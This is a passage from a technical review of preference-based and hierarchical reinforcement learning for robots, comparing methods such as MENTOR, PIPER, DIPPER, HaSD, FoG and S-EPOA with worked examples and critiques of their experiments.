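Hiranaka and colleagues tested SEED on two simulated tasks and three on a real Franka arm, including sweeping a toy into a dustpan. They report that SEED learned more safely and in fewer attempts than standard reinforcement learning, and with much less human effort than rating every low-level command. In simulation, however, hand-written rules produced the ratings. On the real arm, one person trained the robot twice on each task, so the results are little evidence of how well it would learn from different trainers.

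### Comparing subgoals

*MENTOR* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trains both levels of the hierarchy. The judge sees two situations, each with the agent's present position s, a proposed subgoal g and the final goal g*, and picks the better proposal. The Bradley-Terry formula is used to fit a reward r(s, g, g*) to these choices, with one reward per proposal rather than a sum over a clip. This reward trains only the upper policy. The lower policy gets a reward of 1 for reaching its subgoal.

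Zhou and colleagues expect people to favour subgoals close to the final goal, even when the lower policy is not ready for them. MENTOR therefore subtracts a penalty for distance:

r(s, g, g*) − α max( d − k, 0 )

Here d is the estimated number of steps to the subgoal as a fraction of the episode, and k is the distance the lower policy can currently manage. A network learns d from recent episodes, with a training target of 1 for subgoals the agent failed to reach. The program regularly tests the lower policy, raising k when the policy succeeds often enough and lowering k when the policy fails too often.

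In one test environment with four rooms, an agent has to get from the lower-right room to the upper-right room through the two rooms on the left. Suppose the final goal has a learned reward of 0.9 and a distance of 0.8, while the first doorway has a reward of 0.4 and a distance of 0.2. With k = 0.3 and α = 5, the goal scores 0.9 − 2.5 = −1.6 and the doorway scores 0.4, so the upper policy sends the agent to the doorway. Once k has grown to 0.8, the goal scores 0.9 and becomes the better choice.

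Without any labels, MENTOR needed an average of 3,522 episodes to succeed every time. With 10 labels every 100 episodes, or about 180 in all, it needed 1,820. A person could give that many labels in 9 to 15 minutes at the pace of the 2017 contractors. With 50 labels every 25 episodes, or about 15 times as many in all, it still needed 1,406 episodes.

A program supplied most of these labels. In the four-room environment, it computed them from a hand-written reward that leads the agent from room to room, so the labels contained the solution to the maze. Zhou and colleagues also collected human labels for two tasks. People disagreed with the program on 10% to 20% of questions, yet the agent learned at a similar speed from either set of labels. Zhou and colleagues argue that the hierarchy limits the damage from wrong labels, which can lead to a poor subgoal but cannot corrupt the lower policy's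 movements. This is plausible, but each test with human labels was a single run.

### Fitting a reward model without a human judge

*PIPER* (2024) also trains a reward model for the upper policy, but a program does all the judging. It compares two series of subgoals, together with the states the agent reached, by giving each series the score

Σ [ r + α V(s, g) ]

where r is 0 if the agent is at the final goal when its time for the subgoal runs out and −1 if it is not. V(s, g) is the return that the lower policy expects from trying to reach subgoal g.

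Early in training, almost no attempts reach the final goal, so most would score the same. The program therefore picks a state that one of the two attempts passed through and compares the two attempts as if that state had been the goal. For example, if the goal is to push a block to the left of the table and neither attempt does so, but one gets it to the centre, that attempt is preferred when the centre is the substitute goal. This technique, called hindsight relabelling, considerably sped up learning on the block-pushing and pick-and-place tasks.

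The term with V is meant to favour subgoals that the lower policy can reach. Its weight α is at most 0.0001. The lower policy loses 1 point per step until it reaches its subgoal, so with γ = 0.99, V cannot fall below −100 and the term changes the score by at most 0.01 per subgoal. Reaching the goal changes the score by 1, so by this formula V can only break ties. Removing the term clearly hurt performance on the pushing and placing tasks, so ties were presumably common there.

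PIPER then recalculates the upper policy's stored rewards with the reward model, which the paper says eliminates non-stationarity. That claim is too strong, because the buffer also stores where the agent ended up. If an old attempt at the microwave handle stopped 20 centimetres short, the new reward may be high, but the critic still learns that choosing the handle leaves the gripper short of it. The reward model also keeps changing during training, so PIPER uses a copy that changes more slowly, which made learning much more stable.

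PIPER succeeded more than half the time on difficult tasks where most competing methods made no significant progress. On every task except the maze, PIPER's lower policy also learned from one human demonstration, and so did the competing methods. An ordinary agent with a hand-designed dense reward did better on the easier tasks but failed completely at opening a microwave door.

### Training the upper policy directly

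DIPPER, which Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) present in *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL*, does without the reward model. It treats the hierarchy as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation sits inside another. The upper policy should do as well as possible at the task, on the condition that the lower policy is as good as it can be at the subgoals it receives:

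V(s, g) − V*(s, g) ≥ 0

V* is the return the best possible lower policy would expect. Since V can never exceed V*, the condition holds only when the two are equal. DIPPER turns it into a term with weight λ, which gives each subgoal an implied reward of

r̂(s, g) = β log π(g | s) − λ [ V(s, g) − V*(s, g) ]

The program adds these up over each series of subgoals and trains the upper policy with a loss of the same form as CPL's.

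Suppose the upper policy gives two subgoals equal probability and the judge prefers the first. If the lower policy handles both as well as possible, the predicted probability of that preference is 50%, and the loss has a slope of size 0.5. If V falls 2 short of V* on the first subgoal, then with λ = 1 the predicted probability is 88% and the slope is 0.12. The push towards the preferred subgoal is then about a quarter as strong until the lower policy closes that gap.

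The term is less suited to subgoals that are physically impossible. No lower policy can put the gripper inside a wall, so V and V* are equally low there and the gap is zero. In practice, DIPPER estimates V* by training V for a few extra steps, which would not show that a subgoal is impossible either. Even so, the agent's subgoals were closer to the states it reached when the term was included than when it was removed.

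The labels again come from a program, which counts how often each series brought the agent to the final goal. Singh and colleagues describe the labels as stationary because they depend only on states already reached, but an earlier version of the lower policy reached those states. A plan that lost a comparison because the lower policy controlled the arm poorly still counts as bad after that policy improves, until newer comparisons outweigh the old one.

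DIPPER used about 10,000 comparisons per task and improved on competing methods by up to 40% on the harder tasks, but several older methods beat it in the maze. It outperformed a version of PIPER without hindsight relabelling, the technique that had helped PIPER most on two of the tasks they share. That win therefore doesn't show that dropping the reward model is better.

### Whether a computed preference is a human one

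The five methods differ in what the judge assesses and in how much of the judging people did.

| Method | What the judge assesses | Source of the labels in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Pinsler and colleagues | the result of a grasp or throw | hidden reward with noise |
| SEED | a skill and its parameters, before the robot moves | rules in simulation, people on the real arm |
| MENTOR | a single subgoal | mostly a program, people in two tests |
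| PIPER | a series of subgoals and the states reached | goal test and the lower policy's value |
| DIPPER | a series of subgoals and the states reached | goal test |

Pinsler's hidden reward stands in for a person, as SkiP's simulated teacher does, and a person could replace it without changing the algorithm. PIPER and DIPPER instead offer computed labels as a lasting substitute for human answers, on the grounds that collecting enough answers is impractical or too expensive. Using them this way on a real robot requires a program that detects when the task is complete, and such a program is a simple reward function.

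A goal test reflects a person's choice of goal but leaves out everything else people care about. *PIPER* gives the example of people who prefer routes that avoid hitting walls, and suggests adding more rewards to the formula to capture this. Someone would have to write those rewards by hand, which is the work that preferences were supposed to replace.

Labels that depend on the lower policy's value, V, are further still from a human preference, because they reflect what the robot can do rather than what anyone wants it to do. Suppose a robot arm has practised shoving a kettle across the hob but has hardly ever lifted it. V is higher for subgoals the arm can reach by shoving, so when two plans tie on the goal test, the label favours shoving. After the arm practises lifting, the label may switch even though no person's preference has changed.

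Ability still matters, because a plan is useless if the robot cannot carry it out. But it is better to keep ability out of the labels, as MENTOR does by learning the direction from the judge and the difficulty from the agent's own attempts. DIPPER also puts V in the loss rather than the labels, so human answers could replace its goal test without other changes. PIPER and DIPPER provide some evidence that learning from comparisons can make a hierarchy easier to train, but they do not test whether people's answers would be consistent or informative enough to have this effect.

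### Hand-built and learned skills

Hand-built skills like SEED's remove the instability because the lower level never changes. They also make the robot's next action easy to understand. A trainer who sees "pick" and a dot on the broom handle knows where the gripper will go and how it will get there.

High-level choices can also be readable when the lower policy is learned. Unlike SkiP's codes, MENTOR's subgoals are positions, which its labelling screen shows as circles on a map of the rooms. But approving a position does not determine the route to it. The lower policy might knock over a glass on the way to a sensible subgoal, and the trainer would find out only afterwards.

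Hand-built skills limit what the robot can do, and someone has to write them. SEED's five skills, for example, include none for turning a knob or pouring water. The experiments with PIPER and DIPPER also tested RAPS, an agent that chooses among hand-designed skills. It did very well in the maze, where it only needed to move in a straight line, but made little progress on the other tasks. Those comparisons come from researchers proposing a rival method, and the tasks gave a reward only for success, so the results don't show that hand-built skills are unsuitable for manipulation in general.

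For Pinsler's grasping robot, people chose the three grasp types and fixed the finger movements for each, so the upper policy's choice has a clear meaning. The robot still learns the position and orientation of its hand, and refining these produced nearly all of the improvement in its success rate.

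## Discovering new skills under human preferences

Without recordings, hand-built skills or a task reward, an agent usually discovers skills by maximising a measure of how much they differ from one another. This measure does not reflect whether people would want the skills. Since 2023, several methods have added human guidance while the agent is still learning the skills.

### Diversity as mutual information

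In DIAYN, the method of Eysenbach and colleagues, a discriminator network q(z | s) guesses the code z, drawn at random for each episode, from the states the agent visits. The agent's reward at each step is

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that code. With ten equally likely codes, p(z) is 0.1. If the discriminator gives the right code a probability of 50%, the reward is about 1.61, and at 99% it is about 2.29.

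On average, this reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between states and codes:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the code before seeing a state, and H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The bound is exact when the discriminator's probabilities are correct.

With ten codes, the reward cannot exceed log 10, or about 2.30. An agent at 99% therefore has almost nothing left to gain, even if its skills look alike. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that neural networks easily pick up tiny numerical differences, so ten poses a centimetre apart can earn as much reward as ten ways of walking. In the paper's tests with a robot arm that started far from an object, DIAYN and another mutual-information method never learned to move the object.

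### Diversity as distance travelled

Newer methods use the Wasserstein dependency measure, which keeps growing as skills move further apart. It is based on the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance. An equivalent definition is

I_W(S; Z) = max { E[f(s, z)] for pairs that occur together − E[f(s, z)] for independent draws }

where f is any function that changes no faster than a chosen distance d allows.

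To make this computable, the methods set f(s, z) = φ(s) · z, where the network φ turns a state into a point with as many coordinates as z. If the codes average zero, the second term vanishes. Looking only at the final state s_T leaves the average of φ(s_T) · z. The starting state s₀ does not depend on the code, so φ(s₀) · z also averages zero, and subtracting it changes nothing:

E[ (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z ] = E[ Σ (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z ]

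Each term in the sum becomes the reward for one step:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,  with ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ d(x, y)

The code now acts as a direction. If a step changes φ by (0.8, 0.6), the reward is 0.8 under the code (1, 0) and −0.8 under (−1, 0). Standing still gives zero reward. The constraint prevents the reward from being increased simply by scaling up φ.

The choice of distance d determines which differences between states count. *Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee et al., 2024) summarises the main options. LSD uses the straight-line distance between the lists of numbers that describe two states. METRA uses the smallest number of time steps needed to get from one state to the other, which also works when the states are camera images.

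### Why diverse skills include rolling and flipping

Neither kind of reward includes posture or safety. If a four-legged robot can roll across the floor, rolling satisfies the distance objective, and the robot may learn it more easily than coordinated running. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, METRA mostly taught such a robot to roll. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025) found that METRA's skills flipped Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, in over 70% of episodes when the agent learned from images.

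The formula also explains why the agent ignores danger along the way. The rewards over an episode add up to (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z, which depends only on where the agent starts and ends. Apart from discounting, the agent therefore gets the same total reward for going through a fire as for going around it.

One early remedy was to choose by hand which features of the state should vary, such as position or speed. This limits the diversity of the skills but doesn't make them safe, because a robot can still vary its position by rolling or by entering a forbidden area.

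### Discovering skills only in preferred regions

Controlled Diversity with Preference (CDP), which Hussonnois and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses comparisons to decide where in the state space the agent should look for skills. It repeats four stages.

1. Fit a reward. The program fits a reward model r̂(s) to a teacher's comparisons and scales its scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. Mark the preferred region. The program keeps the states that score at or above a threshold β.
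3. Divide the region among the codes. An autoencoder with a fixed list of codes assigns each code to a part of the region. Its decoder, q(s | z), gives the probability of a state under each code.
4. Explore. The agent collects new experience, with a reward for preferred states, for states it has seldom visited and for reaching the part of the region that belongs to its code.

The exploration reward adds these three aims together:

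r = r̂(s) − log ρ(s) + log q(s | z)

where ρ(s) is how often the agent visits a state. After exploration, the final skills train on log q(s | z) alone.

Suppose a room has 100 squares and the agent has ten codes. Without a threshold, each code covers about ten squares. If only 20 squares pass the threshold, each code covers two, and the skills differ in ways that matter within that region.

Hussonnois and colleagues first tested CDP on a point that moves around a two-dimensional room, with a simulated teacher that preferred the top right corner. When they gave CDP full coverage of the room and the true reward, all of its skills went to that corner, while the same framework without preferences spread its skills across the room. This confirms that the threshold works when the reward model is perfect. In a harder test, the agent had to explore the room itself and learn the reward from comparisons.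 It visited preferred states more often than an agent that used the learned reward but did not restrict discovery to a region.

They also tested CDP on Half Cheetah in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with a teacher that preferred moving backwards. When the program divided up the raw joint positions and velocities, the agent learned nothing relevant. The researchers then replaced the raw state with the last hidden layer of the reward model, reasoning that this layer should represent what matters to the teacher. The agent learned to move backwards at various speeds, much as it did when they told the program to use velocity. This result is promising because no one had to choose the feature, but the paper includes only one MuJoCo task, and the skills mainly had to differ in speed.

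The threshold β gives some control over the diversity of skills. On Half Cheetah, speeds varied most at β = 0.5. A high β favoured skills that travelled far but resembled one another. A low β also gave less variety in speed, because it admitted short movements that were easier to learn.

### A good destination by a bad route

CDP's final reward specifies where the agent should go but not how it should get there. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, give the example of a humanoid robot that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back. When they tested CDP in a room with four hazardous areas, it found a variety of safe destinations but reached some of them in undesirable ways.

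CDP's reward may even encourage shortcuts. Because log q(s | z) is low until the agent reaches its part of the region, each extra step on a detour reduces its total reward. The agent therefore gains by cutting through a hazard and has no incentive to avoid it.

Their newer method, Human-Aligned Skill Discovery (HaSD), scores every step:

r = α r̂(s, a) + (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

The first term is a reward model fitted to comparisons, and the second is LSD's diversity reward. The weight α sets how much alignment (agreement with the teacher's preferences) counts relative to diversity.

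In an invented example, a direct route through a hazard takes the agent 10 units from its starting point, while a detour takes it only 9 in the same time. The hazard reduces the total preference reward by 10, and the two routes are otherwise equal.

| α | Direct route | Detour | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | direct route |
| 0.05 | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 | 9 | direct route |
| 0.2 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 9 | detour |

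If both routes ended in the same place, any positive α would favour the detour. The size of α matters more when avoiding a hazard means covering less ground.

HaSD starts with α at zero, so the agent explores before it gets any feedback. In the navigation task, the first comparisons come after 30,000 steps. The paper's settings list ten rounds of 128 comparisons for this task, which would take a person one to two hours at the pace of the contractors in the 2017 experiments. A program made the comparisons in the main experiments, and the researchers made them in a smaller test.

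HaSD's skills covered most of the safe area and largely avoided the hazards. The comparison method, SMERL, works in the opposite order, first maximising a reward and then rewarding diversity only in behaviour whose return stays close to the best. SMERL was slightly better aligned than HaSD but covered much less of the room, whether it used the true reward or one learned from preferences (SMERL+PbRL).

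The navigation test makes the two aims easier to combine than they might be elsewhere. The teacher's formula penalises hazards but also rewards distance from the starting point, so the preference reward encourages exploration as well as safety, and some of HaSD's coverage may come from it. A teacher who cared only about avoiding hazards would provide a harder test of the balance, because an agent could satisfy that teacher by standing still.

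Tests with simulated robots show a similar overlap. On a simple point robot and a racing car, HaSD balanced coverage and safety better than LSD did. On an ordinary car, a four-legged robot called Doggo and an Ant robot, LSD failed to learn useful skills, so HaSD relied mostly on the preference reward. These robots rarely entered hazards under LSD because they barely moved. In another room, where the teacher wanted a box pushed as far as possible, HaSD moved the box over a larger area than LSD did, whichever robot was used.

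### Using the discovered skills

To test whether the skills were useful, the HaSD researchers trained a second policy to choose among them. The agent started at a random safe position, had to reach a random safe goal, and received a reward only on arrival. The second policy had no information about hazards, so any caution had to come from the skills. The results cover 1,000 goals and nine training runs.

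| Skills from | Goals reached | Hazard cost |
|---|---|---|
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| LSD | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| SMERL+PbRL | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| SMERL with the true reward | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD's success rate was one percentage point lower than LSD's, and its hazard cost was 44% lower. SMERL+PbRL had an even lower hazard cost but missed almost a third of the goals, probably because its skills covered too little of the room. The table does not include CDP, so it cannot show whether scoring the whole route makes skills more useful than choosing good destinations does.

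Hussonnois and colleagues rank HaSD first by adding its rank for success to its rank for cost. This gives the two rankings equal weight, but their relative importance depends on the application. If the costs are averages over all attempts, HaSD is better than SMERL+PbRL whenever missing a goal is worse than about 10 units of hazard cost. LSD is better than HaSD only above about 530 units, a very rough figure because their success rates are so close. For a delivery robot on an empty floor, HaSD looks like a good compromise. If a single collision could injure someone, even SMERL+PbRL's cost would be too high.

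The second policy also chose a new skill at every time step, although the skills had been trained with one code for a whole episode. The test shows that the codes are useful as a set of actions, but not that each skill is safe when run alone for a whole episode.

### Choosing the balance after training

Finding a good α by trial and error would mean training the agent several times, perhaps with new labels each time. α-HaSD instead makes α an input to the policy, π(a | s, z, α). Each training episode picks α at random from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and uses that value in both the policy and the reward. After training, the user can change α without retraining the agent or providing more labels.

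At α = 0, the skills spread across the whole room much as LSD's do. As α increases, they avoid the hazards more strictly and cover less ground. The policy also handled values between those it had trained on, such as 0.4, but failed outside that range, so the user can adjust the balance only within limits set before training.

Changing α also cannot correct a poor reward model. With only 40 labels, HaSD's alignment fell to about the same level as that of LSD, which uses no labels. HaSD still handled small label budgets better than SMERL+PbRL, whose first stage depends entirely on the learned reward. With few labels, α-HaSD still offered a range of trade-offs, but they were worse overall and varied more between runs.

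The reward model judges a route step by step, so each step's input must also include any part of the past needed to recognise what the teacher likes. In another experiment, the teacher preferred L-shaped routes. A single position cannot show whether the agent has turned a corner, so the researchers gave the policy and the reward model the last three positions. The resulting routes looked L-shaped.

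### Guidance from videos

DoDont, the method of Kim and colleagues, replaces comparisons with a few videos of good and bad behaviour. A classifier p̂(s, s′) looks at two successive frames and predicts whether they come from a good video. It trains on yes-or-no labels, as SkiP's extraction classifier does, but each label applies to a pair of frames and not a whole recording. The classifier's output then multiplies METRA's diversity reward:

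r = p̂(s, s′) · (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

This is equivalent to using the classifier as the distance d, so desirable movements count as longer. With four videos of running and four of random movement, a four-legged robot learned to run upright in all directions, including some not in the videos. One video of each kind was enough to teach it to run. Learning took much longer without the penalty for bad behaviour.

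Multiplying the rewards has an advantage over HaSD's sum. Suppose running has a classifier score of 0.9 and a diversity reward of 1, while rolling scores 0.1 but travels slightly further, for a diversity reward of 1.2. The products are 0.9 and 0.12, so running clearly wins. Adding the classifier score with a weight of 0.2 instead gives 1.18 for running and 1.22 for rolling. Running wins only if the weight exceeds 0.25. A sum also rewards the agent for standing still in a good pose, which a product does not.

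On Cheetah, none of the sums Kim and colleagues tried matched the product. But they tested only one task, in which the robot had to avoid one side of the track, and they acknowledge that careful tuning might close the gap. They also added a classifier's score rather than a reward learned from comparisons, so the result raises a doubt about HaSD's formula but is not conclusive.

DoDont uses only eight videos, but someone has to produce the ones that show good behaviour. For the walking robots, these videos showed expert agents that had been trained on the true task reward for over two million steps. For the kitchen, they came from the existing D4RL recordings. DoDont therefore suits a robot that can already perform some of the desired behaviour, and is less useful if nobody can yet control the robot well or write a reward for the task.

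The classifier can also learn the wrong distinction. METRA needs a coloured floor to infer the robot's position from images, but a classifier can use the same colours, instead of the robot's posture, to separate good videos from bad. Kim and colleagues avoided this when teaching posture by giving the classifier images with a plain floor and the policy the simulator's exact state. Yang and colleagues gave both the classifier and the policy images with the coloured floor, and DoDont's skills then flipped Cheetah in more than 35% of episodes. This test is harsher than DoDont was designed for, but a robot with only a camera could face the same problem.

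### Guidance from language models

Language-guided skill discovery (LGSD), from Rho and colleagues, uses a language model to decide which states differ in a meaningful way. The model describes each state in a sentence, and another network turns the sentence into a vector e(s). The distance between two states is

d(s, s′) = 1 − cos( e(s), e(s′) )

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. If two states have the same description, their distance is zero and moving between them earns nothing.

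The user controls discovery through the prompt. To keep an Ant robot in the northern half of a plane, the user asks for the robot's coordinates when it is in the north and the same fixed sentence everywhere in the south, so exploring the south brings no reward. For the robot arm, the user asks for the distance from the gripper to the object until the object moves, and for the object's position after that. The agent first learns to approach the object and then to push it.

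With this prompt, LGSD's skills moved the object 0.5 metres on average, five times as far as the next best method. The other methods received all the robot's measurements without being told which ones mattered. The result shows that this information helps, but not that a language model is the best way to supply it. The prompts specify the rules in coordinates, such as treating a negative y as south, and a programmer could have written the same rules directly.

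The language model's judgement is also limited to what the prompt covers. The Ant prompts describe location but not posture. In the later goal-reaching tests, Rho and colleagues still used a hand-written safety rule that ended an episode whenever the Ant's torso dropped below 0.31 metres, partly to discourage rolling.

LGSD needs no human labels, but its repeated queries take time and computing power. Rounding similar states together and storing the answers reduced the number of queries. The method also needs exact measurements to describe and cannot evaluate camera images.

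### Guidance from generated code and images

FoG, the method of Yang and colleagues, also multiplies METRA's reward by a score. A desirable state scores 1, and any other state scores a smaller number c, usually 0. (They call this number α, but its effect is the reverse of α in HaSD, since a lower value is stricter.)

When exact measurements are available, a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude writes the scoring function once, before training. For Half Cheetah, the chatbot wrote a Python function that treats the robot as flipped when its body angle exceeds 90 degrees. A person can read and correct this function much more easily than a reward model.

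When only images are available, FoG uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. The program checks whether each image is closer to "The simulated two-leg robot stands normally" or to a similar sentence about flipping over. On Cheetah, the robot flipped least often with FoG's skills among the methods that learned to move around, and it covered about as much ground as with METRA's. Training took about 1.5 times as long as METRA's.

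CLIP can also evaluate postures that are hard to define in code. FoG taught a humanoid to move with its body "twisted", and ten people who compared its videos with METRA's rated FoG's as more twisted 90% of the time. In a second test, with a humanoid held upright by a string, people rated FoG's movements as more like running 70% of the time. People compared only the finished skills. If they had given their preferences during training, they could have corrected movements that matched the word but looked wrong.

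FoG's scores contain errors, and strict scoring can stop the agent from exploring. At the strictest setting, c = 0, a four-legged robot flipped in less than 20% of episodes but stayed near its starting point. Raising c to 0.1 eliminated the flips and let the robot travel further, probably because a robot that earns nothing in bad states has little incentive to leave them.

Combining instructions was harder. Yang and colleagues asked Cheetah to avoid both flipping and the right side of the track, and gave a score of 1 only to states that met both conditions. The robot stopped flipping but did not avoid the right side. In the kitchen, the arm moved to different areas depending on the description, but the researchers found no way to use the resulting skills for the kitchen tasks.

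### Choosing a form of guidance

The methods differ mainly in when a person contributes and how much of the judgement a program has to infer.

| Method | What a person provides | Main cost | Observed problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDP | comparisons during training | labelling time | bad routes to good destinations |
| HaSD | comparisons during training | labelling time | poor alignment with 40 labels |
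| DoDont | good and bad videos | obtaining the good videos | classifier judged floor colour |
| LGSD | a prompt with rules | language-model queries | arm did not cover the whole permitted area |
| FoG | short descriptions | slower training | robot stayed put or ignored an instruction |

If the requirement can be stated as a simple rule, writing that rule by hand may work best. Kim et al. and Yang et al. both tested a version of METRA with a hand-written score of 1 in safe areas and 0 in hazardous ones, and it avoided hazards better than either of their own methods. The hand-written approach did worse when Cheetah had to run without flipping, because running sometimes triggered the flip penalty and the two parts of the score conflicted.

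Comparisons are most useful when nobody can anticipate what the agent will discover, because videos and written descriptions cover only the dangers that people thought of before training. If a robot stops rolling but starts dragging itself on its side, a teacher who is still comparing clips can reject the new movement in the next round. HaSD allows for this, although its simulated teachers applied the same formula throughout. None of these papers compares human preferences with videos or foundation models on the same task, so it is unclear how often this flexibility would justify the extra labelling.

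## Which judgement to ask of the human

The teacher marks recordings as good or bad in SkiP, and picks the better of two clips in HaSD. A person can also name what a clip shows, such as "running" or "backflip". Each kind of judgement provides information that the others don't.

| Judgement | Example | Most information per answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | "That lift is acceptable" | 1 bit | which of two acceptable lifts is better |
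| Better or worse | "The first lift is smoother" | 1 bit | whether either lift is acceptable |
| Which kind | "That is a lift" | log₂ n bits for n kinds | whether it is a good lift |

With five kinds to choose from, an answer can carry up to 2.3 bits, and with 17 kinds up to 4.1. Answers reach these limits only if all the options are equally likely and the person answers reliably, since a guess carries no information.

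### Clips that people cannot tell apart

Comparisons become guesses when the two clips are about equally good. *S-EPOA*, a paper from the 2025 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, tested this on four tasks in which simulated robots walk or run. Labellers compared pairs of 1.5-second clips whose true returns differed by 500, 100 or 10, with 60 pairs at each difference. Their choices agreed with the true return less often as the difference shrank.

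The labellers were the researchers themselves, working from instructions that closely followed the reward, so other people would probably agree with the reward less often. The returns also seem to be for whole episodes, not clips, because these tasks give at most 1 point per step and two 50-step clips cannot differ by 500. A clip from the episode with the higher return may show the robot stumbling, and a labeller who rejects it counts as wrong despite judging the clip correctly.

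*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with five participants and 105 questions. Each participant saw a video of a four-legged robot in the desired posture, then chose the closer of two candidates or answered "can't decide". When the candidates were about equally far from the target, participants answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time. They could always decide once the two distances differed by more than 0.4 on the researchers' scale, which is roughly the difference between a perfect posture and one that is 16 cm too low and tilted by 4 degrees.

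### Why disagreement among reward models favours near-ties

*S-EPOA* offers a proposition that choosing questions by disagreement among reward models, as Christiano's team did, favours pairs with similar returns.

Suppose each reward model estimates a clip's return with a random error of variance c, independent for every clip and every model. Let D be one model's estimate of the gap between two clips. D combines two errors, so its variance is 2c. The model's predicted preference is P = 1 / (1 + exp(−D)), an S-shaped curve that is steepest at D = 0, where its slope is 0.25. For small errors, the variance of P is the variance of D times the square of the slope:

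Var(P) ≈ 2c · [P(1 − P)]²

At a true gap of 0, P is 0.5 and the variance is 2c × 0.25² = 0.125c. At a gap of 3, P is about 0.95 and the variance is about 0.004c. The evenly matched pair therefore scores about 30 times as high, although a person would find the other pair much easier to judge.

This linear approximation exaggerates the effect when the errors are large. The proof in *S-EPOA* uses a different approximation, which gives a much smaller ratio, about 3 in favour of the near-tie, if each estimate has a standard deviation of 1.

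The assumption of independent errors is more doubtful. A network that overrates one clip will overrate a nearly identical clip by nearly the same amount, so the errors largely cancel in D. If the errors have a correlation of 0.97, the near-tie's variance falls to about 0.004c and its advantage disappears. The proposition therefore applies best to clips that look different but have similar returns. In practice, c also varies between clips because reward models make larger errors on unfamiliar behaviour, and disagreement may lead the program to ask about that behaviour instead.

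Experiments still suggest that the problem is real. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated teacher that skips a pair when its two returns are too close. On four tasks, the teacher could answer only 13% to 32% of the questions that OPRL, an existing method, chose by disagreement, compared with 36% to 50% of those from a basic method that doesn't use disagreement.

### Comparing clips from different skills

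The remedy in *S-EPOA* is to learn skills first and then compare clips of skills that differ in quality.

1. Discover skills. The agent practises without a task reward, as in the discovery methods above.
2. Estimate each skill's quality. A network R(z) learns to predict the total reward that the current reward model would give to a trajectory of skill z.
3. Choose pairs. From a random sample, the program picks the pairs with the highest score.
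4. Train one policy. The agent tries out 50 random codes on R, keeps the best one, and trains the policy under that code with the learned reward.

The score for a pair of clips from skills z₀ and z₁ is

I = (1 + |R(z₀) − R(z₁)|) · (1 + Var(P))

with both the quality gap and the variance rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose one pair has the highest possible variance but a quality gap of only 0.1, so it scores 1.1 × 2 = 2.2. Another has a variance of 0.4 and a gap of 0.9, so it scores 1.9 × 1.4 = 2.66, and the program asks about that one.

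The formula gives a bonus only when two skills differ in predicted quality. Even skills as different as hopping and crawling earn no bonus if R rates them equally. R depends on the learned reward, so its ratings mean little until the human has answered the first few batches of queries.

In the main experiments, a simulated teacher guesses when the returns of the two full trajectories differ by less than ε times the recent average return. ε therefore sets a threshold, although the paper calls it the error rate. If the recent average is 500 and ε is 0.3, the teacher guesses whenever the returns are less than 150 apart. On the four walking and running tasks, with ε at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, S-EPOA outperformed PEBBLE and three later methods in most cases, while the others were unstable and sometimes failed. S-EPOA also did well on three Meta-World tasks at ε = 0.2.

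The table shows how many pairs the teacher could tell apart at ε = 0.3. The last two columns assume that half of its guesses are right.

| Task | Clear pairs: disagreement | Clear pairs: skills | Correct answers: disagreement | Correct answers: skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 33% | 48% | 66% | 74% |
| Walker, running | 24% | 46% | 62% | 73% |
| Quadruped, walking | 36% | 38% | 68% | 69% |
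| Quadruped, running | 25% | 29% | 63% | 64% |

Choosing by skill makes a clear difference for Cheetah and Walker but hardly any for the four-legged robot. The researchers ran their ablations on the four-legged running task, where both the early practice and the new selection rule improved the results. Since the rule raised the share of correct answers by only one or two points there, the early practice probably accounts for most of the improvement. Replacing the skill discovery method with DIAYN or another alternative made little difference.

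S-EPOA also learned faster and reached a higher score with a teacher that never guessed, so avoiding confusing questions cannot be its only advantage. Its agent practises for 500,000 to 1,000,000 steps before the first question, while PEBBLE's agent practises for 9,000. The fairest test of the selection rule is the ablation that keeps the long practice but selects questions by disagreement, but it covers only one task.

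Labelling still takes a lot of human time. The Meta-World tests used 30,000 comparisons per task, which would take a person 25 to 42 hours at the pace of the 2017 contractors. In a smaller test, the researchers labelled 60 pairs per method for each of the walking and running tasks, and their labels agreed with the true return more often on S-EPOA's pairs. But with 60 answers, each agreement rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

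### Easy questions and useful questions

A question can also be too easy. If one clip shows Walker running and the other shows it lying on its back, anyone can answer, but the reward model may already predict the answer correctly.

In experiments by Mu and colleagues, OPRL's questions were the hardest to answer, yet it produced better policies than the basic method on all nine tasks. OPRL also combines several reward models, which may explain part of its lead. Mu's team proposes CLARIFY, which represents each clip as a point and moves the points for two clips apart when the teacher can distinguish them. It favours pairs at distances where clear answers have been common, then selects among them by disagreement. When the researchers instead chose the pairs most likely to get clear answers, success fell from 78% to 61% on one task and from 68% to 49% on another, probably because the questions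 became too alike.

With human labellers and 100 questions per run, CLARIFY reached a return of 421 on the Walker walking task, compared with 266 for OPRL. People gave a clear answer to 63% of CLARIFY's questions and 53% of OPRL's. Their answers matched the true reward 87% of the time for CLARIFY and 67% for OPRL. These results are averages over three runs.

An older rule weighs both considerations without using skills. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) scores a question by its information gain:

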